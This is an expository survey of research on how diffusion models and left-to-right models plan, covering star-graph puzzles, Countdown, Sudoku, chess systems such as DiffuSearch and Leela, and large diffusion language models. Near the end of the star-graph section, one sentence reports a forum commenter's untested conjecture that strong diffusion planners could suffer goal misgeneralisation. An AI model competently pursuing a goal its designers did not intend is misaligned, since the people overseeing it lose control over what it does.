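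Their experiments fit this account. They trained small models from scratch and fine-tuned a larger pretrained one, GPT-2 large, on 200,000 puzzles. On new puzzles of the same shape and size, the models did about as well as choosing an arm at random. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, failed the same way. When given a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time on most graphs, even when it led away from the goal. Training on reversed routes let even the small models solve the puzzle.

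The cheat harms learning by using up the training signal. But *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reports that models also failed when trained to predict only the first node after the centre, which leaves no later nodes on which to use the cheat.

### What a diffusion model does with the same puzzle

A masked diffusion model can fill in a route in any order, so it could write the end of the route first. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. It compared a left-to-right model with a masked diffusion model built on the same 12-layer network with 21.5 million parameters. Both could train on up to 50 million puzzles, with no repeats. A model passed when it got more than 95 percent of complete routes right on ten checks in a row.

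Both models could reach high accuracy, but as the graphs grew, the number of training examples required rose rapidly for the left-to-right model and much more slowly for the diffusion model. With two arms and routes of ten nodes, the left-to-right model had still not reached the required accuracy when training stopped. The gap remained when Trainin and colleagues used smaller and larger networks, and when they used Mamba as the left-to-right model. They also compared full-scale language models, but those differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

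When the diffusion model revealed one node per step, it started at the goal and worked back to the centre. Trainin and colleagues then changed the puzzle in three ways to find out whether this order explained the gap:

- In the reversed version, both models learned to write the route from the goal to the centre.
- In the junction-only version, both models wrote just the first node after the centre.
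- In the hinted version, the prompt gave away the first two nodes of the route, so neither model had to choose an arm.

In each version, the two models needed about the same number of examples. The junction-only version is the most informative because the diffusion model could still read the graph description in both directions but had nowhere to write the intermediate nodes. Reading in both directions wasn't enough to keep it ahead, so its advantage on the original puzzle seems to come from being able to write the end of the route first.

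The training curves support the same conclusion. The diffusion model's accuracy rose in a single jump. The left-to-right model's accuracy jumped at the same point in training, then plateaued for a long time before jumping again. Trainin and colleagues infer that both models learned single lookups at the first jump, but the left-to-right model still had to learn to chain them. The left-to-right model's internal representations also encoded each node's distance from the centre, while the diffusion model's mostly did not.

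### Starting from the middle, and writing in blocks

The star graph is unusually well suited to working backward, because only the forward direction has a junction. Trainin and colleagues therefore built a two-sided star, with a junction near each end of the route. The prompt also named a node in the middle that the route had to pass through. The diffusion model learned this puzzle too, working outward from the middle node in both directions. It had evidently learned something more flexible than writing from right to left. But the named node gave it an easy place to start, so this experiment doesn't show how the model would do without one.

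A model can lose this advantage when it writes in blocks. Some large diffusion language models divide their output into blocks and finish each one before starting the next, which *ParallelBench* (2025) calls semi-autoregressive. Trainin and colleagues split a ten-node route into two blocks of five. The model wrote forward in the first block, which contained the junction, and mostly backward from the goal in the second. The goal was in the prompt throughout, but the model couldn't write the second half of the route until it had committed to the first.

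### Revealing several symbols at once

People often have diffusion models reveal several symbols per step to save time. Trainin and colleagues tried this on a graph with two arms and routes of 20 nodes, revealing the symbols with the highest predicted scores at each step.

| Nodes revealed per step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per node | 0.9996 | 0.9957 | 0.7555 | 0.3555 |

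The averages for the larger steps overstate the model's accuracy on the harder positions, because some positions near the ends of the route are easy. With eight nodes per step, accuracy in the middle of the route fell to about 4 percent, compared with about 2.6 percent for a random pick from the graph's 39 nodes. At most about 4 percent of the complete routes can therefore have been correct. The model also stopped writing the route backward and began writing from both ends.

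Errors of this kind have two possible sources. Let $S$ be the set of positions that the model reveals together, $v$ the symbols already visible, $q$ the true distribution and $p_\theta$ the model's. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the total error as

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} D\big(q(x_i \mid v),\, p_\theta(x_i \mid v)\big)}_{\text{wrong predictions}} \;+\; \underbrace{D\Big(q(x_S \mid v),\, \prod_{i \in S} q(x_i \mid v)\Big)}_{\text{ignored dependence}},$$

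where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero when they are the same.

The second term arises because the model chooses each symbol in $S$ independently of the others. Suppose a ball can get round a corner by going N then E or E then N, and the recordings contain both equally often. Each symbol is then N half the time. A model that reveals both at once will produce N N or E E half the time, and neither gets round the corner. Better training can't prevent this, because the prediction for each position is already correct. *ParallelBench* also treats dependence between symbols as a limit that even an optimal model can't overcome.

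In the star graph, however, the prompt determines the whole route, so the second term is zero and a perfect model could reveal all 20 nodes in one step. The errors at four and eight nodes per step must come from wrong predictions, because the network could not reliably follow that many links in a single pass. Taking more steps helps because the model can build on nodes it has already written.

Planners that use Gaussian noise, such as Diffuser, don't reveal steps in any order. But a fixed goal's influence spreads backward through their plans, which resembles the backward order in the star graph. These experiments don't test whether this brings the same advantage.

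### Left-to-right models can learn the puzzle too

Trainin and colleagues trained left-to-right models that solved most of the graphs they tried, which Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had not. The new models succeeded partly because they trained on far more puzzles, and partly because they learned to predict the graph description as well as the route. Models trained on the route alone, with the same 50 million puzzles, failed. Trainin and colleagues suggest that predicting the description forces a model to represent the graph's structure, but they leave the exact mechanism open. The original failure came from how the models were trained and doesn't show that left-to-right models are incapable of the task.

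*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports several other remedies, including hiding parts of the correct prefix during training, setting goals partway along an arm, and mixing graphs of different sizes. Frydenlund argues that they all work by giving the model simpler versions of the same problem, so it can learn to trace back two links before it has to trace back four. They all worked on small graphs, but worked less well as the graphs grew.

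Frydenlund also doubts that planning makes the puzzle hard. In one experiment, models first had to write a list that paired the first node of each arm with its last node. This required following each arm to its end but not choosing between arms, yet the models learned the task in only 4 of 80 trials. He therefore warns against using the star graph to judge planning methods. His warning seems right, and it applies to the diffusion model's success as much as to the left-to-right model's failure, because the puzzle mainly measures how easily a network learns to follow a chain of links without writing down the steps.

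A left-to-right model can also be trained to predict further ahead without changing how it generates. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added outputs that predict later symbols during training, then ignored those outputs during generation. With 500,000 training puzzles on star graphs with two arms and five-node routes, predicting one extra symbol raised accuracy from 50 to 100 percent.

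Huang and colleagues' explanation is easiest to follow on a three-node route from the centre through a middle node to the goal. When the model has to choose the middle node, the extra output has to predict the goal, which is already in the prompt. This teaches the network's first layer to retrieve the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the link that ends at the goal and identify the middle node from it. The network thus works backward from the goal, even though it writes the route forward. For a simplified two-layer network, they prove that ordinary training initially pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal. They also found the backward pattern in a standard eight-layer network.

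The gains from this method vary a lot by task. Huang and colleagues also tested it on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Predicting seven symbols at a time raised accuracy only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, it raised accuracy from 10.4 to 87.5 percent. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that predicting four symbols at a time failed on a star graph with five longer arms, while training a model to predict the order of upcoming symbols gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100 percent accuracy on star graphs for a model that also learns to predict its own next internal state. At least on small graphs, a model that learns about future steps during training can do without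 access to them during generation.

Trainin and colleagues conclude that their diffusion model found a shortcut and did not learn to look ahead. The shortcut, working backward from the goal, is a good way to plan if only the route matters. But it limits how far the result applies to other problems, such as chess, where a player doesn't know the final position in advance. A commenter on an AI safety forum has conjectured, without testing the idea, that strong diffusion planners would take into account consequences further in the future, and so be at risk of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

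### When neither direction is easy

*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests models on a puzzle that reversing the route doesn't solve. Each graph contains the true route and one distracting path, which meets the route at a random point. The *planning distance*, which ranges from 0 to 5, is how many nodes ahead a model has to look to tell the right branch from the wrong one. Because the puzzle is symmetric, a short distance in one direction is a long one in the other.

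With 50,000 training examples, the left-to-right model solved the puzzles only at distances 0 and 1, and a model trained on reversed routes solved them only at distances 4 and 5. At distances 2 and 3, where the puzzles were hard from both ends, both models did little better than guessing. A diffusion model of the same size was perfect at all six distances. Left-to-right models with up to 1.5 billion parameters also failed with this amount of data, although a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters succeeded. The graphs were also small, and the hardest junction was never more than a few links from one end of the route.

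Ye and colleagues explain the results by *subgoal imbalance*, meaning that some symbols in a sequence are much harder to learn than others. A left-to-right model always predicts a hard symbol from the symbols before it, while a diffusion model learns to predict it with many different sets of symbols hidden. Sometimes the next node is visible and the answer takes one lookup, and sometimes most of the route is missing. Learning the easy cases seems to help with the hard ones. When Ye and colleagues hid every node after a difficult one, so that the diffusion model had the same information as a left-to-right model, its error was still lower. Part of the benefit comes from training and remains even when the model has no access to future steps.

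Results on Countdown support this explanation. With four numbers, Ye and colleagues' diffusion model solved 91.5 percent of the problems, compared with 45.8 percent for a left-to-right model of the same size. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, the left-to-right model wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87. The first two equations are correct, but they leave numbers that can't make 87, so the model finished with a false one. Arithmetic errors appeared in 48.9 percent of its final equations, compared with 0.2 percent of its first equations. A correct solution starts with 16 / 4 = 4, which looks no better than other first steps until one works out what the remaining numbers can make.

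The order in which the diffusion model revealed symbols made only a modest difference in Countdown. It solved 85.6 percent of the problems when it revealed symbols at random and 91.5 percent when it revealed the easiest first. Even when it revealed the entire answer in one step, it solved 75 percent. Writing the answer backward may explain the result on the star graph, but it can't explain most of the model's advantage in Countdown.

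### The price of a free order

This kind of training gives the model many more prediction problems to learn. For sequences of ten symbols, a left-to-right model has to solve ten. A masked diffusion model has to predict every hidden symbol for every possible set of hidden symbols, which makes $10 \times 2^9 = 5{,}120$ problems. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of these problems can be intractable even when the data is simple to generate. For example, suppose each sequence lists randomly chosen colours for a set of points and then states, for each pair of points, whether their colours differ. The statements are easy to predict once the colours are known, but recovering hidden colours from a limited number of statements can be too hard for any fast algorithm, if a conjecture from statistical physics holds.

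The same problem is milder in ordinary text. Kim and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model predicted text worse in random order (a loss of 3.245) than from left to right (3.171).

The model can choose the order in which it generates symbols. This helps because real models are better at some predictions than others, so they can make the easy predictions first and use the results to help with the hard ones. By the chain rule, a model that predicted the probabilities of every hidden symbol correctly would produce the same distribution in any order.

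Kim and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which position to fill: pick one at random, pick the one whose most probable symbol has the highest probability, or pick the one with the largest *margin*, the gap in probability between the top two symbols. Suppose that in one Sudoku cell the model gives 0.49 to a 3 and 0.48 to a 7, while in another it gives 0.45 to a 5 and at most 0.1 to anything else. The highest-probability rule fills the first cell, even though 3 and 7 are almost equally likely there. The margin rule fills the second, where the gap is at least 0.35.

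| Puzzles solved (percent) | Sudoku | Zebra logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right model, no order supplied | 9.73 | 80.31 |
| Left-to-right model, trained with a solving order for each puzzle | 87.18 | 91.17 |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.88 | 76.9 |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability first | 18.51 | 98.5 |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin first | 89.49 | 98.3 |

For each puzzle type, the three diffusion rows use the same trained model, so on Sudoku, changing only the order in which it filled in cells raised the score from about 7 to 89 percent. The diffusion model also slightly beat a left-to-right model seven times its size that had learned from good solving orders. Ye and colleagues report 100 percent on Sudoku, but Kim and colleagues point out that those puzzles were probably much easier, because a similar model using the highest-probability rule solved all of them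 but only 18.51 percent of the Sudoku puzzles in the table.

Kim and colleagues then tested the models on Sudoku puzzles that require backtracking or a strategy absent from the training data. Scores fell to 49.88 percent for the diffusion model using the margin rule and 32.57 percent for the left-to-right model trained with solving orders. A good order helps less when no cell is safe to fill in, and the diffusion model can't try a digit and take it back because revealed symbols normally stay fixed.

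A model can also learn the order in which it fills in positions. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) trains a small extra network to choose positions where prediction errors are likely to be low. This method outperforms the common ordering rules on logic tasks that are sensitive to order.

Starting with the easiest symbols can work badly on more open-ended problems. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Flexibility Trap* that diffusion language models working on mathematics and code tend to put off the uncertain symbols that matter most for exploring different solutions, which narrows the range of solutions they find. A model can safely leave a difficult Sudoku cell until later, because there is only one right answer and each new digit makes it easier to find. But in a proof, the uncertain word may decide which method to use, and by the time the model returns to it,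 the surrounding text may fit only one choice.

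## What did the chess experiments show?

In chess, unlike in the star graph, a model has no known goal to work backward from, and an opponent makes every second move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network picks better chess moves when it also generates what might happen next. Its system, DiffuSearch, clearly outplayed networks of the same size trained on the same games. The reason is harder to establish, but most of the benefit seems to come from learning to predict future boards, and much less from using those predictions during play.

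### How DiffuSearch picks a move

DiffuSearch receives the current board as a string of 77 characters and generates the moves and boards that follow. With a horizon of 4, the full sequence is

$$s_0,\; a_0,\; s_1,\; a_1,\; s_2,\; a_2,\; s_3,\; a_3,$$

where $s_0$ is the current board, $a_0$ is the next move, $s_1$ is the board after that move, and $a_1$ is the opponent's reply. The training positions come from games that people played on the website Lichess, but the moves in the sequence do not. Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that searches through possible continuations, supplied the best move for each side.

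DiffuSearch is a masked diffusion model. Its training hides only symbols that come after $s_0$. The network sometimes has to predict the next move while parts of the later boards are visible, or a board from the move that led to it.

To play, DiffuSearch starts with everything after $s_0$ hidden and takes 20 denoising steps. At each step the network predicts the symbols, and the sampler hides those predicted with the least confidence again. It hides 95 percent of the symbols after the first step, 90 percent after the second, and so on until none are hidden. DiffuSearch then plays only $a_0$ and plans again after the opponent's reply, an approach called receding-horizon control.

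Ideally, the system would choose the move with the highest total probability over all possible continuations $z$:

$$p(a_0 \mid s_0) = \sum_z p(a_0, z \mid s_0).$$

The number of continuations grows exponentially with the horizon, so DiffuSearch instead looks for the single most probable combination of a move and a continuation. That combination may not start with the move that is most probable overall. Suppose a quiet move has a probability of 0.6, spread evenly over ten continuations, and a check has a probability of 0.4, all on one forced continuation. The quiet move is more probable overall, but each of its combinations has a probability of only 0.06, so DiffuSearch's rule favours the check.

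### Results against other networks

Ye and colleagues compared DiffuSearch with several alternatives built on the same 8-layer network, with about 7 million parameters. A one-step policy predicted Stockfish's move directly. A second system used a network to score every legal move and played the highest-scoring one. A third used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly simulates possible continuations. It ran 100 simulations per move, using the one-step policy to suggest moves to explore and a value network to estimate who was winning.

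The table gives each system's Elo rating from an internal tournament, the percentage of 10,000 puzzles it solved completely, and the percentage of test positions in which it chose Stockfish's move.

| | Elo | Puzzles | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on 10,000 games** | | | |
| One-step policy | 1075 | 3.95 | 22.10 |
| Policy with tree search | 1186 | 6.85 | 27.34 |
| Scoring every legal move | 1294 | 12.74 | 31.50 |
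| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 39.49 | 41.31 |
| **Trained on 100,000 games** | | | |
| One-step policy | 1467 | 20.83 | 36.58 |
| Policy with tree search | 1469 | 20.71 | 38.05 |
| Scoring every legal move | 1521 | 24.25 | 39.76 |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.46 | 48.66 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. DiffuSearch was rated 653 Elo points above the one-step policy with the smaller dataset and 528 above it with the larger one. It also did better with 10,000 games than any of the alternatives did with 100,000. Stockfish, which had supplied the training moves, was still rated far higher, at 2689.

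DiffuSearch's win over tree search is weak evidence of how it would do against a well-guided search, because the search it beat relied on a poor value network. Playing by the value network alone gave a rating of 1028 with the smaller dataset and 1078 with the larger one. Adding tree search to the policy raised its rating by 111 points in one case and 2 in the other. Search helps much more when the networks are good. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two systems that learned chess by playing against themselves. Tree search with 400 simulations added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's.

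### What the predicted future has to contain

Ye and colleagues then varied what the network had to predict, using 10,000 games throughout. They trained a left-to-right model and a masked diffusion model on each kind of sequence and measured how often each model chose Stockfish's move.

| What the model predicts | Left-to-right | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Next move only | 22.10 | 23.36 |
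| Next move and future moves | 26.62 | 15.07 |
| Next move and future boards | 24.93 | 41.19 |
| Next move, future moves and boards | 27.39 | 41.31 |
| Next move, future moves, boards and win estimates | 25.59 | 40.69 |

Almost all of the diffusion model's improvement came from predicting future boards. Predicting future moves without the boards made it perform worse than predicting no future at all. When the model predicted boards, adding moves raised accuracy by only about a tenth of a point, probably because two successive boards already reveal the move between them. Estimates of who was winning didn't help either.

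How the sequence was generated also mattered. A network that learned to output all the moves and boards at once scored 20.61, slightly below the one-step policy. Gaussian diffusion scored 31.91, well below masked diffusion's 41.31. A version that replaced symbols with random ones instead of hiding them scored nearly as high as masked diffusion, at 40.08. Discrete corruption seems to suit chess better than continuous noise, but hiding symbols isn't essential.

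### Search, or a lesson in the rules?

Ye and colleagues describe what DiffuSearch does as implicit search. They say that information about the future reaches the next move through the network's attention layers and the repeated denoising steps, so the model can revise the move based on what would follow. But predicting boards could also help more simply, by teaching the network how the pieces move and how each move changes the board. A network that had learned this would choose better moves even if it did not use the future it generated.

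In one ablation, Ye and colleagues kept Stockfish's choice for the next move but replaced the later moves in the training sequences with random ones. Accuracy was 39.47 percent when the boards correctly showed the results of those random moves, but fell to 22.69 percent, about the same as with no future, when the boards were random too. Correct boards after random moves therefore gave about 90 percent of the full improvement over the one-step policy. Random moves show very little about how good players would continue, so a model could hardly learn to search from them, but they do show the rules. However, the first future board in each sequence showed the result of Stockfish's move, so even these sequences contained one useful consequence.

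But the left-to-right model trained on the same moves and boards, so it had the same opportunity to learn the rules, yet it scored only 27.39 percent. Learning the rules therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the way the model learns them also matters. Ye and colleagues attribute the left-to-right model's small advantage over the one-step policy to the extra examples of positions and moves in each sequence.

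Two-way training probably helps the model choose moves. In a left-to-right model, what the network learns about later boards can affect the next move only through shared weights. A diffusion model doesn't have this limit, and the diffusion planner for Atari games in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) did better with longer plans, although it executed only the first action. During training, DiffuSearch often predicts a move while part of the resulting board is visible, so it can learn directly how a move relates to its result. This explains why two-way training would help, but it doesn't show whether the generated boards are useful during play.

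Another experiment helps to separate the two. Ye and colleagues trained a single diffusion model on sequences with different horizons, so they could choose how much of the future it generated during play. When it generated none, it chose Stockfish's move 34.71 percent of the time, compared with 23.36 percent for a model never trained on futures. Generating one future board and move raised this to 38.11 percent. About three-quarters of the improvement over the model never trained on futures was therefore present without generating any future during play. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two models encoded positions in the sequence differently, but the difference is large.

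This model got slightly worse as it generated more of the future. It had trained on at most three future steps, and its accuracy fell to 32.72 percent with seven. Models trained separately for each length didn't have this problem, but they gained little from looking further ahead after the first step. Their accuracy rose from 23.36 percent with no future to 37.35 with one step, 41.31 with three and 41.69 with seven, the longest future that Ye and colleagues tried. A search would normally benefit more from looking further ahead.

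The generated futures were also poor when the model had trained on 10,000 games. Only half of the moves it predicted three steps ahead were legal, and 3 percent were the best move. A random pick from the full list of 1,968 possible moves would be legal about 1.6 percent of the time, so the model had learned something about the rules. But the first predicted board followed from the model's own move only 37 percent of the time, and the third board followed from the move before it only 3 percent of the time. It is hard to see how examining such boards could account for a lead of 19 percentage points in move accuracy.

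Training on 100,000 games made the predicted futures much more accurate. More than 99 percent of the predicted moves were legal, and 94 to 99 percent of the boards matched the moves before them. Predictions this accurate could help the model choose a move, but Ye and colleagues ran their ablations only with the smaller dataset. As the data increased, DiffuSearch's lead over the one-step policy in choosing Stockfish's move shrank from 19 to 12 points, as one would expect if a network can also learn the rules from more games. But its lead on puzzles stayed at 36 to 38 points. Puzzles depend more on what happens several moves later, so lookahead may still have contributed there.

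### Changing the opponent's reply

A more direct test is to change the generated future and see whether the model then picks a different move. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, did this with a video model fine-tuned on pictures of chess puzzles. The model marks a move on the board, draws the resulting board, marks the reply, and continues for up to eight moves. As with DiffuSearch, training on the continuation improved the first move. With a million puzzles, accuracy was 41.7 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for a model that drew only the first move and its result.

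Razlighi and colleagues then fixed the frames showing the opponent's reply, using either a reply that refuted the model's first move or a weak one. If the model used the reply to select its first move, the refutation should have changed that move. Under either condition, the first move changed in only 0.8 percent of 1,000 puzzles. Razlighi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the continuation when it selects a move. The evidence is strong but not decisive, because the first move remained visible during the test, which may have kept the model from changing it.

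The model's generated replies would have been a poor guide anyway. After a correct first move, the model generated the opponent's best reply 51 percent of the time, but after a mistake this fell to 29 percent. The replies it generated after a mistake left the player who made it with a chance of winning that was, on average, 36 percentage points higher than the best reply would have. Search is valuable in chess largely because it finds the reply that refutes a bad move, but this model tended to generate replies that made bad moves appear to work.

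Razlighi and colleagues studied why training on the continuation helps so much even though the model doesn't use it during play. They used a map of two mirror-image corridors, where a single wall in one of them determines the right first step. A model trained only on the first step almost always chose correctly when the wall was one cell away, but did no better than chance when it was five cells away. A model trained to draw the next eight steps of the route was right at least 99 percent of the time up to eight cells away. Drawing the route breaks the long connection between the wall and the first step into short ones, because each step is easy to predict from what lies beside it. With eight times as much training, however, the first-step model also solved every map, so the continuation reduced the training needed but wasn't necessary to solve the task.

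The chess results suggest the same. With 80,000 puzzles, the model trained on continuations got 11.0 percent of first moves right. A model trained on the same moves as separate examples got 6.3 percent right with equal training and 12.0 percent with 2.3 times as much.

In the corridors, the content of the continuation mattered a lot. Training videos that showed steps wandering away from the route didn't help with walls five or more cells away, whereas in chess, random moves had helped DiffuSearch nearly as much as good ones. This may be because any legal sequence of chess moves illustrates the game's complicated rules, while a corridor has almost no rules to learn. In Connect Four, training on continuations made no difference in hard positions and slightly reduced accuracy in ordinary ones.

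Razlighi and colleagues also found that more denoising can make the choice of move worse. After one step, the video model's output shows several faint moves on top of each other. In a version trained on three million puzzles, picking the strongest of these was right 63.9 percent of the time. After all 30 steps, the output showed a single move, which was right 56.4 percent of the time. Full denoising samples each move in proportion to its probability, so a move with a probability of 60 percent comes up only 60 percent of the time, even if every alternative is much less likely. In this model, at least, the later steps don't work as a search for a better move.

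### Strong chess without a generated future

For a chess network, DiffuSearch is small and had little training data. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish labelled every legal move in each position with an estimated chance of winning, which gave 15.3 billion labels. To play, the system picks the legal move that the transformer scores highest, without generating any future boards or replies.

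This system reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and 2299 against other programs. These ratings come from different pools of players and aren't comparable with DiffuSearch's tournament rating. The puzzle results are easier to compare because Ye and colleagues used the same 10,000 puzzles. The large transformer solved 95.4 percent, and a version with 9 million parameters, only slightly larger than DiffuSearch, solved 88.9 percent. DiffuSearch solved 58.46 percent after training on a hundredth as many games.

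Given enough labelled data, a network can therefore learn to solve most of these puzzles without predicting the future. Predicting the future may mainly help a network learn more from a small dataset. Ruoss and colleagues also found that when they trained on 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, fitting the training positions at the expense of new ones. Ye and colleagues also used 10,000 games for their main ablations, so part of DiffuSearch's advantage may come from resisting overfitting. Nobody has yet shown how much of that advantage would remain with 10 million games. It wouldn't necessarily shrink with more data, because in Razlighi and colleagues' experiments the benefit of training on continuations grew from 2.3 percentage points with 80,000 puzzles to 8.0 with a million.

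Because the large transformer chose every move separately, it sometimes failed to finish games it was clearly winning. It gave many moves almost the same score and could switch between different ways of winning. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had a winning chance above 99 percent. The transformer remained weaker than Stockfish, and the researchers were unsure whether a larger network would close the gap.

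Both systems depend on Stockfish for their training labels. Ye and colleagues left training through self-play, the method AlphaZero uses, for future work. Better networks can also be combined with explicit search. *Chessformer* (2026) improved the network that Leela uses to choose moves, and the full engine became stronger when it searched with the new network.

### Lookahead inside Leela's network

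A network that outputs only one move may still work out later ones internally. DiffuSearch's results hint that this internal computation is important. Increasing the model's depth from 2 to 16 layers raised its move accuracy from 26.6 to 42.9 percent, while adding denoising steps helped only modestly. The one-step policy did not improve with more than two layers.

The best evidence of lookahead inside a chess network comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which studied Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. Information can pass between squares in any direction, but the network outputs only probabilities for the next move.

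Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They changed each board slightly so that the best move was different. They then ran the network on the original board while replacing the internal values for one square with those from the changed board. If this made the correct move much less likely, the values for that square must have mattered.

The square where the player's *following* move would land, after the opponent's reply, had far more influence on the network's choice of move than most other squares. Replacing that square's values in the tenth layer typically had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carried information from this square back to the square where the immediate move would land. Blocking that single connection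 substantially reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values, and it identified where the player's following move would land with 92 percent accuracy. The same classifier was only 15 percent accurate on a network with random weights.

So Leela's network had learned to use a later move in choosing an earlier one, although it never outputs the later move. Jenner and colleagues call this lookahead rather than search, because they followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles that were likely to require lookahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary positions.

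*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer and alternative lines. Cruz found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, but the seventh was hard to detect. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one possibility, though how it does so varied greatly with the type of position.

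Diffusion models can develop something similar without training on sequences of future moves. Razlighi and colleagues tested an image model that had learned to draw only its own next move. A simple classifier predicted the opponent's reply with an average precision of 47.8 percent from the model's internal values, compared with 40.9 percent from the board and the correct move.

But lookahead doesn't guarantee a good move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have played after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network had the right answer at an intermediate layer but gave a different one at the end. The network showed the same signs of lookahead in these puzzles. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the later layers tended to replace them with safer moves. When Sandmann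 and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to weaken this preference, it recovered the correct move in 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8 percent and a move that delivered immediate checkmate only 28.8 percent. Lin and colleagues traced the error to the network overestimating the importance of a defensive pawn.

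## Do large diffusion language models plan better than left-to-right ones?

The graph and chess experiments used small networks trained on one task. Large diffusion language models learn from general text, so researchers can compare them with ordinary chatbots on the same tests. On short puzzles such as Countdown and Sudoku, they have often beaten left-to-right models of similar size. On mathematics and code, the diffusion models often do better when they write roughly from left to right. Left-to-right models can make up much of the difference on puzzles by writing out their reasoning before they answer.

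### How a diffusion language model writes

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, starts with a reply of fixed length, for example 256 hidden tokens. Like DiffuSearch, it reveals its most confident predictions first, so the end of a reply can appear before the middle.

Many diffusion models write a long reply in blocks, which partly restores left-to-right order, as in the star-graph experiments. If each block is one token, the model writes strictly from left to right. With 32-token blocks, it can choose any order within a block, but it can't change the first block after starting the second.

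Some diffusion models generate text in nearly left-to-right order even without a strict block rule. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model, at its default settings.

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer model that writes in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens instead of hidden ones, so the model can still change a token it accepted earlier in the same block. The sampler chooses which predictions to accept by their *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. It accepts predictions from the lowest entropy upward until their total entropy exceeds 0.1, then replaces all the other tokens with new random ones. For example, if the three most certain predictions each have an entropy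 of 0.06, the sampler accepts two of them. The model takes about 12 steps per block on average, or roughly 20 tokens per step. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) found that the model's order in practice lies between fully parallel and fully sequential.

### Countdown, Sudoku and trip planning

The best-known evidence in favour of diffusion comes from *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested four models on puzzles including 4-by-4 Sudoku and Trip Planning. The models saw a few worked examples of each puzzle but were not trained on it. In Trip Planning, the model has to fit stays of given lengths in several cities into an itinerary that uses only direct flights.

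| Percent correct | Dream 7B (diffusion) | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 7B (left-to-right) | LLaMA3 8B (left-to-right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 16.0 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Sudoku | 81.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Trip Planning | 17.8 | 16.4 | 3.6 | 8.7 |

In one Countdown puzzle, the models had to make 41 from 81, 84, 82 and 42. Qwen wrote 84 − 81 = 3 and 82 − 42 = 40, then divided 40 by 3. Dream wrote 82 − 81 = 1, 84 − 1 = 83 and 83 − 42 = 41.

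The comparison between Dream and Qwen is more like-for-like than most, because Ye and colleagues built Dream from Qwen's trained weights. They then trained it on another 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code, which might explain some of the gain. But extra training can't explain LLaDA's results, because LLaDA was trained from scratch on about an eighth as much text as Qwen and still beat both left-to-right models on all three puzzles. Diffusion is probably part of the reason these models did better.

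The size of the advantage depends heavily on the test. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (St Sauver, 2026) compared instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and LLaMA. Both solved 19.1 percent of Countdown problems with three numbers. LLaDA solved at most 11.6 percent of 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles without help, far below the 46 percent in the table above.

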